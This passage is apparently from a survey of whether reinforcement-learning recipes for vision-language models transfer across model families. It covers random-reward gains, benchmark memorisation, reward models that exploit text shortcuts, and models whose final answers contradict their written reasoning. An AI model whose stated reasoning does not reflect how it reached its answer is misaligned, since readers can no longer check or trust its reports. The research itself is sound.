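The gray-canvas result is limited evidence, since a model that almost never receives the correctness reward has little to learn from. The caption arm is a better control because its model saw every image and reached nearly the same final reward as the model trained on images alone. But the captions often revealed the answer, and the model trained with them gained 12 points, compared with 32 for the image-only model. Training reward is therefore a poor sign that a recipe has transferred, since models can learn quite different skills while reaching nearly identical rewards.

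The new skill carried over to the separate grounding test, where accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% after 100 steps, but it hardly affected results on tests that used tables or marked plots. Training on the constructed questions alone lowered MathVista accuracy from 68.2% to 53.2% after 30 steps. When those questions made up a third of the training data, MathVista accuracy was 69.6%, and the model kept over 80% of the gain in target-finding on 20-point development scenes. The 3B model also improved on those scenes, from 24.5% to 54.5%.

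All the training runs used Qwen2.5-VL. Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B only as released, by removing the images from questions in ViRL39K, a training set of visual reasoning problems. On questions with free-form answers, Gemma-3 kept 73% of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B kept 48%. On the grounding test, both scored zero without the image. Both models can therefore use shortcuts on ordinary training questions, Gemma-3 apparently more than InternVL3-9B. Blind training might help Gemma-3 more, but that is a guess until someone runs it on both models. The claim that better-designed questions teach a VLM to use the image has also passed a test on only one family, Qwen2.5-VL.

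Accuracy without images needs a correction for guessing before it can show how much a benchmark depends on them. If $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are the accuracies with and without the image and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, the share of real performance that survives without the image is

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Qwen2.5-VL-3B keeps 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. After the correction, these figures fall to 27% and 66%. If both scores rose by a similar amount, the gain on BLINK would therefore be much better evidence of visual learning than the gain on MathVerse.

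### Random rewards

Other controls keep the questions but remove the information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
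| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the cleanest of these controls because it carries no information about the quality of an answer, yet it produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. By contrast, the wrong-answer control rewarded wrong answers that the model had most often given. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these were close to correct, so rewarding them could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning.

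The team repeated the experiment on eight more text models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one, which was less dependable. The Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong, and the two OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct answers. Two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and one that trains on a single example, also worked consistently on Qwen but, with few exceptions, failed to help the other families.

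This limits what we can conclude from experiments with Qwen. A new reward that raises a Qwen model's mathematics score by 20 points may be no better than a random reward, and repeating the test on a second Qwen model doesn't rule that out.

### Why a coin toss can push at all

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. When a coin toss decides each reward, an answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the net update that remains to clipping. Their paper's abstract has included this explanation only since its February 2026 revision.

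Clipping is a rule that GRPO inherits from PPO to discourage large updates. It looks at the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, a positive advantage stops pushing the token up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below $1-\varepsilon$ the opposite holds. Averaged over many coin tosses, the push on a token is

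$$\begin{cases}\text{upward} & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\varepsilon\\ \text{zero} & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\varepsilon\\ \text{downward} & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and it can cross either. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward push is left. The same is true of any token that starts above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. Random rewards would then make a model even more likely to write what it already tends to write.

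One such tendency of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with random rewards. The untrained model was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without, so more code meant a higher score.

The habit helps some models and hurts others. Shao and colleagues made models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4. A training method that strengthens whatever a model already does can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's, even within the Qwen2.5 series.

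Neither code nor clipping fully explains the gains. When the team withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, rewarding the format no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500. Without clipping, random rewards gave erratic results, and some runs improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping bias does not account for the gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that paper as finding that performance could improve whether the model's outputs became more or less varied.

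### Did the model remember the answers?

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test questions. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text alone. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem, and each answered at most 2% correctly.

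The team then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorized, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Exact answers were too rare to give a useful pass-or-fail signal, so the reward measured how close the model's answer $a$ came to the correct value $b$:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, meaning test questions in the pretraining data, is the main reason why random rewards help Qwen.

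The completion test is convincing evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized much of MATH-500, but it is less clear that memorization explains the gains. Besides being new to the model, long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 in having no story to interpret, and they may not bring out the behaviors that random rewards strengthen elsewhere.

Results on MinervaMath, another mathematics benchmark, are also a problem for the contamination account. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for only 0.37% of the problems, about as few as Llama. Yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on MinervaMath and MATH-500 changed the most after training with uninformative rewards. The model may have memorized MinervaMath answers without the exact wording of the questions, but the completion test provides no evidence of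 this.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from training only brought it back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt, a comparison that needs no extra training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text sometimes raised the untrained model's score significantly.

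These objections matter for VLMs because so many use Qwen language models. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B. Memorizing a text benchmark doesn't mean that a VLM has memorized questions about images, but testing a second VLM family built on Qwen can't rule out that the language model explains the gain.

### Model–task alignment

Another account, model–task alignment, holds that the effect of a reward depends on how well the model can already do the task. If the model often succeeds but not consistently, even a weak or random reward may be enough to make it more consistent. A model that can barely do the task needs a reward that identifies good answers. The same model family could therefore appear robust to bad rewards on one task and fragile on another.

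*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes that stronger models would benefit more from random rewards because they make fewer mistakes for those rewards to reinforce. If a coin toss decides whether each answer is rewarded, a model that gets six of eight answers wrong is rewarded for three wrong answers on average, while a model that gets two wrong is rewarded for one.

The subject of the training prompts also matters. Mao and colleagues report that Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on mathematics prompts and on WildChat, a collection of general user conversations. The mathematics prompts improved the model's mathematics scores, but WildChat hardly improved its score on MATH and lowered its score on AMC, a set of competition problems. This difference would be hard to explain if clipping strengthened all likely tokens regardless of the prompt.

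Contamination and model–task alignment are explanations that predict the same result for Qwen on MATH-500, because Qwen has seen the benchmark and is also good at that kind of problem. They predict different results on new problems of a familiar kind, where general ability can help but memory of specific answers can't.

### The same answers and rewards, two learners

Mao and colleagues used problems of this sort, synthetic arithmetic in the style of school word problems. They compared two checkpoints of the text model OLMo-2-7B, identical in architecture and size. The first comes from the end of general pretraining. The second was trained on only 5 billion more tokens, from a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused data.

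Normally each model learns from its own answers, so a stronger model also gets better training material. To remove that difference, the team stored a set of answers, assigned each a reward by coin toss, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They did this with one set of answers from the earlier checkpoint and another from the later one, with 16 runs per set.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
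|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* can't fully account for the difference, which also depends on the checkpoint itself.

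The half of the table that uses the later checkpoint's answers is stronger evidence than the half that uses the earlier checkpoint's. With the earlier checkpoint's answers, a single run reached 80%, and it accounts for most of the later checkpoint's mean gain. Without each learner's best run, the mean gains fall to about 0.4 and 0.2 points, which is hardly a difference. With the later checkpoint's answers, excluding the best runs still leaves mean gains of about 11.7 and 2.3 points. A lab would also need labelled data to pick the run that reached 80% out of the 16.

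When the checkpoints learned from their own answers, the effect of random rewards was just as uneven. The later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average, but only because four of its eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from this stage of training, the mean effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Correct rewards were much more dependable, and with them even the earlier checkpoint gained 79.5 points from its start of 2.5%.

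Starting accuracy didn't determine how much a model would gain. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Their success rates on individual questions may have differed despite the matching averages. But the shared-answer experiment suggests that even identical training material can have different effects, so a lab can't predict from starting scores alone whether a recipe will transfer.

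Mao and colleagues also ran a text version of blind training. They replaced each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on its own line. Even though the rewards were also random, an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

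This result is hard to explain by memorized test answers alone, because the training prompts contained no problem to remember and the test problems were newly generated. It also shows that reproducing a gain in a second model family proves little, since the effect appears here in three families even though neither the problems nor the rewards contained anything about correct solutions. The instruction seems to have been enough to bring out a way of answering that some random updates then reinforced.

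### Moving activations between models

Control experiments that change the reward or the input show which information a gain depends on. Researchers can also look for what changed inside the trained model and test whether that change still works when they move it into the untrained one.

Yan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy trained with uninformative rewards. They ran the original model, replaced its activations (the numbers passed between layers) at one layer with those of the trained copy, and measured how much of the trained copy's accuracy this recovered. Activations from the feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's vector separately, recovered much more than those from the attention heads. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and fell sharply at layer 21.

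The team thinks layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorized answer, and that later layers have adapted to that signal. A transplant at layer 21 or beyond would then fail because the untrained model's remaining layers can't use it. The team also strengthened or weakened particular neurons in these blocks, which raised or lowered performance on contaminated benchmarks.

The experiment shows where in the model a change occurs, but the evidence linking that change to memory is weaker. Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question the model had really learned to solve would also fit that definition. The transplants alone don't single out layers 18 to 20, because recovery was high in the early layers, and the team relied partly on another measure that began to rise at layers 18 to 20. Llama, their comparison model,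 showed almost no recovery. Since Llama models generally gain little from uninformative rewards, there may have been little improvement to recover, whether or not memory was involved.

On LiveMathBench, the benchmark without signs of leakage, accuracy rose slightly, and it rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that training standardized the form of the answers or drew out an existing ability, so even they do not attribute all of Qwen's gains to memorization.

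These transplants were between a text model and a trained copy of it, which mostly share the same internal arrangement. Moving a change from Qwen2.5-VL into a VLM with an unrelated language model would have the same problem as merging a reward model into a VLM with a different base.

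## Tests of trained models and reward models under changed inputs

Papers on multimodal training use "robust" in two senses. It can mean that a method also works on other models, or that a trained model still answers correctly when its inputs change, for example when someone blurs the image or adds a false caption to the prompt. Neither kind of robustness implies the other. A method could raise the scores of five model families by 6 points each, and all five could still miscount the chairs in a photo whenever a caption gives the wrong number.

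Some papers don't separate the two senses of "robust". *RECAP* (Kang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists tests on a larger model, on Chinese benchmarks and on damaged images together as evidence of "robust improvements". Other papers test both senses but on different sets of models. Qiu and colleagues ran RVCO on four backbones but varied the damage to the test images only for Qwen3-VL-8B. In that test they compared RVCO only with other training methods, so the result doesn't show whether the model was less sensitive to damage than before training.

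### Misleading captions and false reasoning

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed the text but not the images. They tested five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, mostly using checkable answers: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. The questions covered simple skills such as counting objects or telling which of two things is closer to the camera.

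In one test, a false caption came before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs" when there were fewer. In another, the model had to continue from a false opening written for its own reasoning. Accuracy fell substantially in both cases. The false content caused the drop, since the uninformative caption "This is an image" made almost no difference and a correct caption raised accuracy a lot. Adding a disclaimer such as "But I could be wrong" recovered some of the accuracy lost to a false caption, but it also removed some of the gain from a true one. The models apparently responded to the wording of the caption more than they checked it against the picture.

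The five models did no better than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the unaltered questions either. Their average accuracy over the five test sets ranges from 68.7% to 72.3%, compared with 72.4% for the original.

Zhao and colleagues report exact losses for a related task, in which the model draws a box around an object that a phrase describes. The table shows how much of the overlap between the model's box and the correct one was lost when the false text put the object on the wrong side of the image.

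| Model | Made from | Overlap lost, false caption | Overlap lost, false reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | 6% | not tested |
| VLAA-Thinker | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 22% |
| Vision-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13% | 11% |
| SpaceR | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39% | 80% |
| Video-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | – | 20% | not tested |
| SenseNova-SI | InternVL3-8B | 2% | not tested |

Four models made from the same backbone lost from 6% to 52% with a false caption, so a model's family is a poor guide to this weakness. Resistance to one kind of false text doesn't guarantee resistance to the other, as VLAA-Thinker shows. Many errors also followed the caption's directions. Video-R1's box moved towards the side the caption named in 70% of cases.

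Three of the four reasoning models lost more than the Qwen model they came from. The developers of all four used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the table whether reinforcement learning caused the larger losses.

The team then tested four closed models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These lost less accuracy than the open models, and a disclaimer often brought their scores close to normal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects a shortcoming in how open models are trained with reinforcement learning. That is possible, but the main comparison is between four commercial systems and five small models that share one backbone, and the two groups probably differ in size, data and much else. The caption test is a fairer comparison than the false-reasoning test, which worked differently for the closed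 models. Because outsiders can't write the opening of a closed model's reasoning, the team put the false text in the prompt and insisted that the model continue from it.

A model can answer wrongly even when it sees the image correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a bunch of bananas with a caption that said there were none. It counted four, but treated the caption as the premise of a logic puzzle and answered zero. Its developer could fix this by changing how the model treats instructions, without improving its vision.

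### Right answers with contradictory reasoning

Some models kept much of their accuracy after a false opening without correcting it. In one case, SpaceR had to say where some yellow apples were, and the false opening put them at the top of the picture. SpaceR continued from the false opening and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

Zhao and colleagues call an answer faithful if it matches the conclusion of the reasoning before it. This is a narrow definition, since an answer can match the written reasoning and still have a different cause. They used Qwen3-32B to judge whether the two matched, and compared its judgments with people's on 600 answers from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial. The judge agreed with the human majority 92% of the time. People found a mismatch in 29% of the answers.

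The models that best withstood false reasoning also had the most mismatches between reasoning and answer, even on unaltered questions. Their accuracy on this test therefore partly reflects answers that don't depend much on the reasoning. That may be harmless to a user who only wants the answer, but it's a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer. This resistance may also be limited to one format. SpaceR mostly kept its answers on multiple-choice questions but lost 80% of its overlap when it had to draw a box.

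The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations. A right answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, and the format alone earned 0.1. During training, accuracy rose on both unaltered questions and those with misleading text, but faithfulness generally fell. So in these runs, reinforcement learning made the model's reasoning a worse guide to its answers, without making the model easier to mislead into wrong answers. The reward plausibly explains this, because a right answer earned full marks even if the reasoning contradicted it.

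Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets, so small differences between single runs here are weak evidence of a real effect.

### How far training on false text helps

One remedy is to include misleading text in training. Zhao and colleagues gave each counting or spatial question a 10% chance each of a false caption, a true caption, a false opening or a true opening, and left it unchanged the other 60% of the time. They included true text because a model trained only on false captions could learn to reject every caption without using the image.

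This brought accuracy with false captions close to its level on unaltered questions, but it helped less against false reasoning. The model often ignored the caption and wrote a new description of the scene, which is harder when the false claim is already part of its own reasoning. Faithfulness still declined.

The team also tried rewarding a right answer only if the reasoning agreed with it. This kept reasoning and answers aligned when used alone, but made training unstable when combined with the misleading text. Copying the added text into both the reasoning and the answer earned the full reward whenever that text was true, which was half the time. One model trained this way was given an image of carrot sticks on a plate with a caption that called them celery sticks, and it answered "celery sticks". The model trained on the same false text without the agreement condition answered correctly.

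*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested six reward designs on a related problem in models that also take audio. None removed the models' shortcuts between sound and vision. The researchers also considered a reward that would be given only if swapping the relevant input changed the answer and swapping the other input did not. They never trained with it, because a check showed that it would be zero for every response. By the end of a response, the answer depended far more on what the model had already written than on the sound or the picture.

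Narrower problems seem easier to solve. *MJ1* (2026) trained a multimodal judge to give the same verdict when two images are swapped, which largely removed its preference for one position. Reinforcement learning can also make models more robust to damaged images, even when that isn't the goal of training. In *SSL4RL*, models trained on puzzles made from images did better than the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B under nearly every kind of image damage. The lead was 5.4 points at the most severe change in contrast.

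### Reward models that barely need the picture

A reward model that ignores the picture can teach other models to ignore it and give wrong answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in reward models built from InternVL2-8B with the Bradley–Terry loss, the kind of reward model that RLHF in the strict sense uses.

They trained one reward model on each of three preference datasets and tested each model on all three. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V had rated the answers. In POVID, the developers had made each rejected answer by inserting hallucinations into a good one. In RLHF-V, people had corrected a model's mistakes. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picked the preferred answer. The last column is for a version trained and tested without images.

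| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V | Same dataset, no images at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 | 85.4 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 | 99.5 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 85.5 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. Guessing would give 50%. The reward model with a perfect score on POVID did no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

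The last column explains much of this. Without images, a reward model can't check whether an answer describes the picture correctly, but it still picked the preferred answer in 85% to 99.5% of pairs. The text in each dataset must therefore contain clues to which answer is preferred. A normally trained reward model uses these clues too, since hiding the images only at test time lowered its score by an average of just 2.8 points.

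Length is one such clue, though its direction varies by dataset. The preferred answer is longer in 68% of RLHF-V pairs but only 32% of POVID pairs. The text-only versions still did well after the team balanced the lengths, so there are subtler clues as well. For instance, POVID's inserted hallucinations often add description that the question didn't ask for, so a reward model can learn to penalize any extra detail.

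More data of the same kind doesn't help much. Increasing the number of VLFeedback instructions from 3,000 to 79,000 raised average accuracy on the other two datasets from 78.8% to 79.3%.

To estimate how much the clues matter, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only version got a pair right. The normal reward model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only version got wrong. This gap probably overstates the role of text, because some pairs are hard or have doubtful labels, and two models with the same starting weights and training data would tend to fail on those together anyway. Comparing two normal reward models trained with different seeds would show how much of the gap to expect without a shortcut.

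Their remedy trains the two versions side by side and gives each pair a weight of

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ are the losses of the text-only and normal versions on that pair. Suppose the text-only version gives the preferred answer a probability of 95% and the normal one gives it 90%. The weight is 0.33. If the probabilities are 30% and 60%, the weight is 0.70. Pairs that text alone can settle count for less, and pairs that seem to need the picture count for more. After training, the team discards the text-only version.

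With an 8B backbone, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose 10.4 points, from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The gain on unfamiliar datasets was 6.8 points with a 4B backbone and 6.4 points with a 2B backbone.

The reweighted models also selected better answers when Li and colleagues used them for best-of-64 selection among InternVL2-8B's answers. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, the policy scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, and 44.5 with the reweighted one. Reweighting improved the result in all nine combinations of dataset and benchmark. It's unknown whether training a policy against these reward models would show the same advantage, and in RewardBench 2, best-of-N results did not predict the results of policy training well.

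Reward models for text have a similar weakness, so images aren't the underlying cause. *reWordBench* (2025) changed the wording of prompts and answers in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy, and some fell well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the drop in accuracy roughly in half on one set of difficult chat questions.

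### Benchmarks that hide failures

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that ordinary benchmarks can't reveal this kind of fragility in trained models. Their experiments use text models, GRPO and checkable answers.

One study trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both the test. The second copy had already seen the questions, so it should have had a large advantage. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, both copies scored 74.0%, up from 68.8% before training. With supervised fine-tuning instead, the copy trained on the training questions scored 42.0% and the copy trained on the test questions scored 64.2%. Results on three other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

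Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test questions out of training no longer shows whether a model trained by reinforcement learning can generalize. But their supervised runs suggest that the same test questions do distinguish a model that has seen them from one that hasn't, as long as the training method can make the model memorize answers. The tiny gap under GRPO may mean only that GRPO causes little memorization and mostly brings out what the model can already do. This would fit with the finding that a tenth of the training questions was enough to reach 73.6%.

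Their stress tests are more worrying. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets that were less and less like the training problems. The 7B model gained 7.3 points on the most similar set but lost 2.5 on the least similar, while the 3B model gained 2.3 and lost 3.8. Each set has only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems, and the steady decline at both sizes is better evidence than the drop below zero.

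Chen and colleagues also rewrote problems to include a false rule that the model had to follow. One problem defined the number of divisors of 12 by adding two numbers that the usual formula multiplies, which makes the answer 5. The model ignored the new rule and answered 6. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% at 7B and from 64.2% to 36.0% at 3B. They report these scores only for trained models, and the original Qwen models might ignore such rules just as often, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

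An average score can also understate how much two models differ on hard problems. A 3B model trained on the easiest problems averaged 72.0% on a balanced test, and another trained on the hardest averaged 78.5%. On the test's hardest problems, they scored 32.5% and 47.5%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments concentrate on Qwen2.5. They also compared training and test questions on Llama-3-8B and found similarly small gaps, but they ran the stress tests only on Qwen. Qwen's mathematics models respond unusually to random rewards, so other model families may not fail in the same way.

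### Comparing families trained in the same way

Most of these weaknesses have no matched comparison across families. Zhao and colleagues tested InternVL3-8B and SenseNova-SI, and both lost accuracy when given false captions or false reasoning, which is good evidence that the weakness isn't peculiar to Qwen. It doesn't show whether the same reinforcement learning would affect Qwen and InternVL3 equally, because nobody trained InternVL3 with the recipe used on Qwen. Li and colleagues used only InternVL2.

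In *RECAP*, the closest match, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B in the same two stages, first on 50,000 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions with checkable answers. Their method gives earlier steps extra credit when the model's attention later returns to the image. It raised all three models' scores on HallusionBench, a hallucination test, by 6.1 to 6.5 points over supervised fine-tuning and by 3.5 to 4.1 points over ordinary GRPO.

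These similar gains are evidence that the method works on more than one backbone, although all three backbones have Qwen language models. The gains don't show whether training made each family more or less sensitive to changed inputs.

Tests of finished models can't supply the missing evidence. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested several model families on the same damaged images. Under the most harmful type of severe damage, Gemma3-12B lost 9.9 points and InternVL3.5-8B lost 12.3. Within Qwen3-VL, the 4B model lost 7.4 points and the 30B model lost 13.9, a larger difference than the one between Gemma3-12B and InternVL3.5-8B. These models also differ in their whole training history, so the losses can't be attributed to reinforcement learning.

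A proper comparison would run one recipe on several backbones, including some with unrelated language models, and use several seeds for each. It would then measure accuracy $A$ with clean and changed inputs, before and after training:

$$\Delta = \big(A_{\text{after}}^{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{after}}^{\text{changed}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{before}}^{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{before}}^{\text{changed}}\big)$$

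A positive $\Delta$ means that training made the model more sensitive to the change. In the box-drawing test, InternVL3-8B lost 20% and its descendant SenseNova-SI lost 2%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6% and its descendant SpaceR lost 39%. The starting scores are essential because testing only the descendants would reverse the order of the two families.

The comparison also has to account for how accurately each model perceives images. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) separates the strength of the evidence a model gets from each input from the weight it gives that input. Suppose the picture favours the right answer by 3 to 1 and a caption favours a wrong one by 20 to 1. A model that weights the picture one and a half times as heavily as the caption would still follow the caption, since $3^{1.5}$ is about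 5, well below 20. A model family that perceives images less accurately could therefore look biased towards text when it isn't. One solution is to adjust the images until every backbone is equally accurate without a caption before adding the false caption.

Judges and reward models need to be tested with the same care. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, edited images so that a false statement about them became true, and checked whether a judge changed its verdict. After a correction for irrelevant changes, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.49 and InternVL3 scored 0.21. But on the original images, Qwen2.5-VL could tell a correct answer from one with a visual error 63% of the time, and InternVL3 could 64% of the time. InternVL3 apparently scored lower on the first test because it missed more of the edits, so an auditor who used only that test could reject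 a judge that does use the image.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) built text reward models with the same methods on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, then tested them on the altered inputs in reWordBench. A multimodal study could copy this design and build on the Qwen-based and InternVL-based reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained for *BaseReward*. Retraining each model on the same comparisons without the images would show whether one family relies on text clues more than the other.

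## How to test and report a claim of transfer

Suppose a lab's RLHF recipe has reduced hallucinations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the lab wants to claim that the recipe works on other VLMs. A broader claim needs more evidence, so the lab should decide exactly what to claim before it plans the experiments.

### Name the claim

A testable version of the claim might read: "The recipe, rerun with new comparisons and a new reward model, lowers the share of image descriptions with invented objects by at least 3 percentage points on VLMs of about 10 billion parameters whose language models are unrelated to Qwen." This specifies what changes, what stays the same, which outcome counts and how large a gain matters. It also fixes the kind of reward, so if the lab switched to answer checks on the new backbones because they were easier to set up, it would be testing a different recipe.

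The lab should write this down before the first run, together with the list of backbones and the main benchmark. Otherwise, with three backbones and five benchmarks, it can choose from 15 results afterwards. If the recipe did nothing and the results were independent, the chance of at least one passing a test at the 5% level would be $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%.

### Choose backbones by ancestry

Researchers often define a family by who released the models, as *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) does for 41 text models from five providers. That definition works badly for VLMs. For example, InternVL3-8B would count as unrelated to Qwen2.5-VL, although both use a Qwen2.5 language model.

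Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Gemma-3-12B would be better choices for the new backbones because neither has a Qwen language model. Llama also feeds images into its language model differently. InternVL3-8B is still useful as a fourth backbone. If the recipe helps Qwen and InternVL but not Llama or Gemma, the first explanation to check is the language model that Qwen and InternVL share.

The lab should also vary size within one family. Gemma 3 accepts images at 4B, 12B and 27B, so running the recipe at each size would show how it scales outside the family the lab developed it on. When the lab averages results over families, it should count the three Gemma models as one family.

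### Give every backbone the same tuning

The lab has probably tried dozens of settings on Qwen. It should train each new backbone once with Qwen's settings unchanged, then tune each with the same small search, say six combinations of learning rate and KL penalty, scored on questions that are not in the final test. The paper should report both results, because a gain that appears only after a search is weaker evidence of transfer.

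### Cross the reward models with the policies

Testing whether the reward model itself can be reused requires policies and reward models from at least two model families, paired in every combination. The numbers below are invented gains, in points.

| Policy | Gain with Qwen-based reward model | Gain with Llama-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | 2 |
| Llama | 3 | 4 |

Write $G_{QL}$ for the gain of the Qwen policy with the Llama-based reward model, and so on. The benefit of a matching reward model is then

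$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(G_{QQ}-G_{QL}) - (G_{LQ}-G_{LL})\big]$$

which is 2 points here. Now suppose the Llama policy had gained 4 points with the Qwen-based reward model and 1 with the Llama-based one. The Qwen row is the same as before, but $M$ is zero, because the Llama-based reward model is simply worse for everyone. The PPO experiment in *REWARDBENCH 2* had only one policy, and so only one row of this table, which is why it couldn't separate the two explanations.

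Both reward models should learn from the same comparisons, with equal numbers of answers from each model family. Neither should be the final grader. Human graders are best, and an AI judge from a third family is a cheaper substitute.

### Add controls and check the scorer

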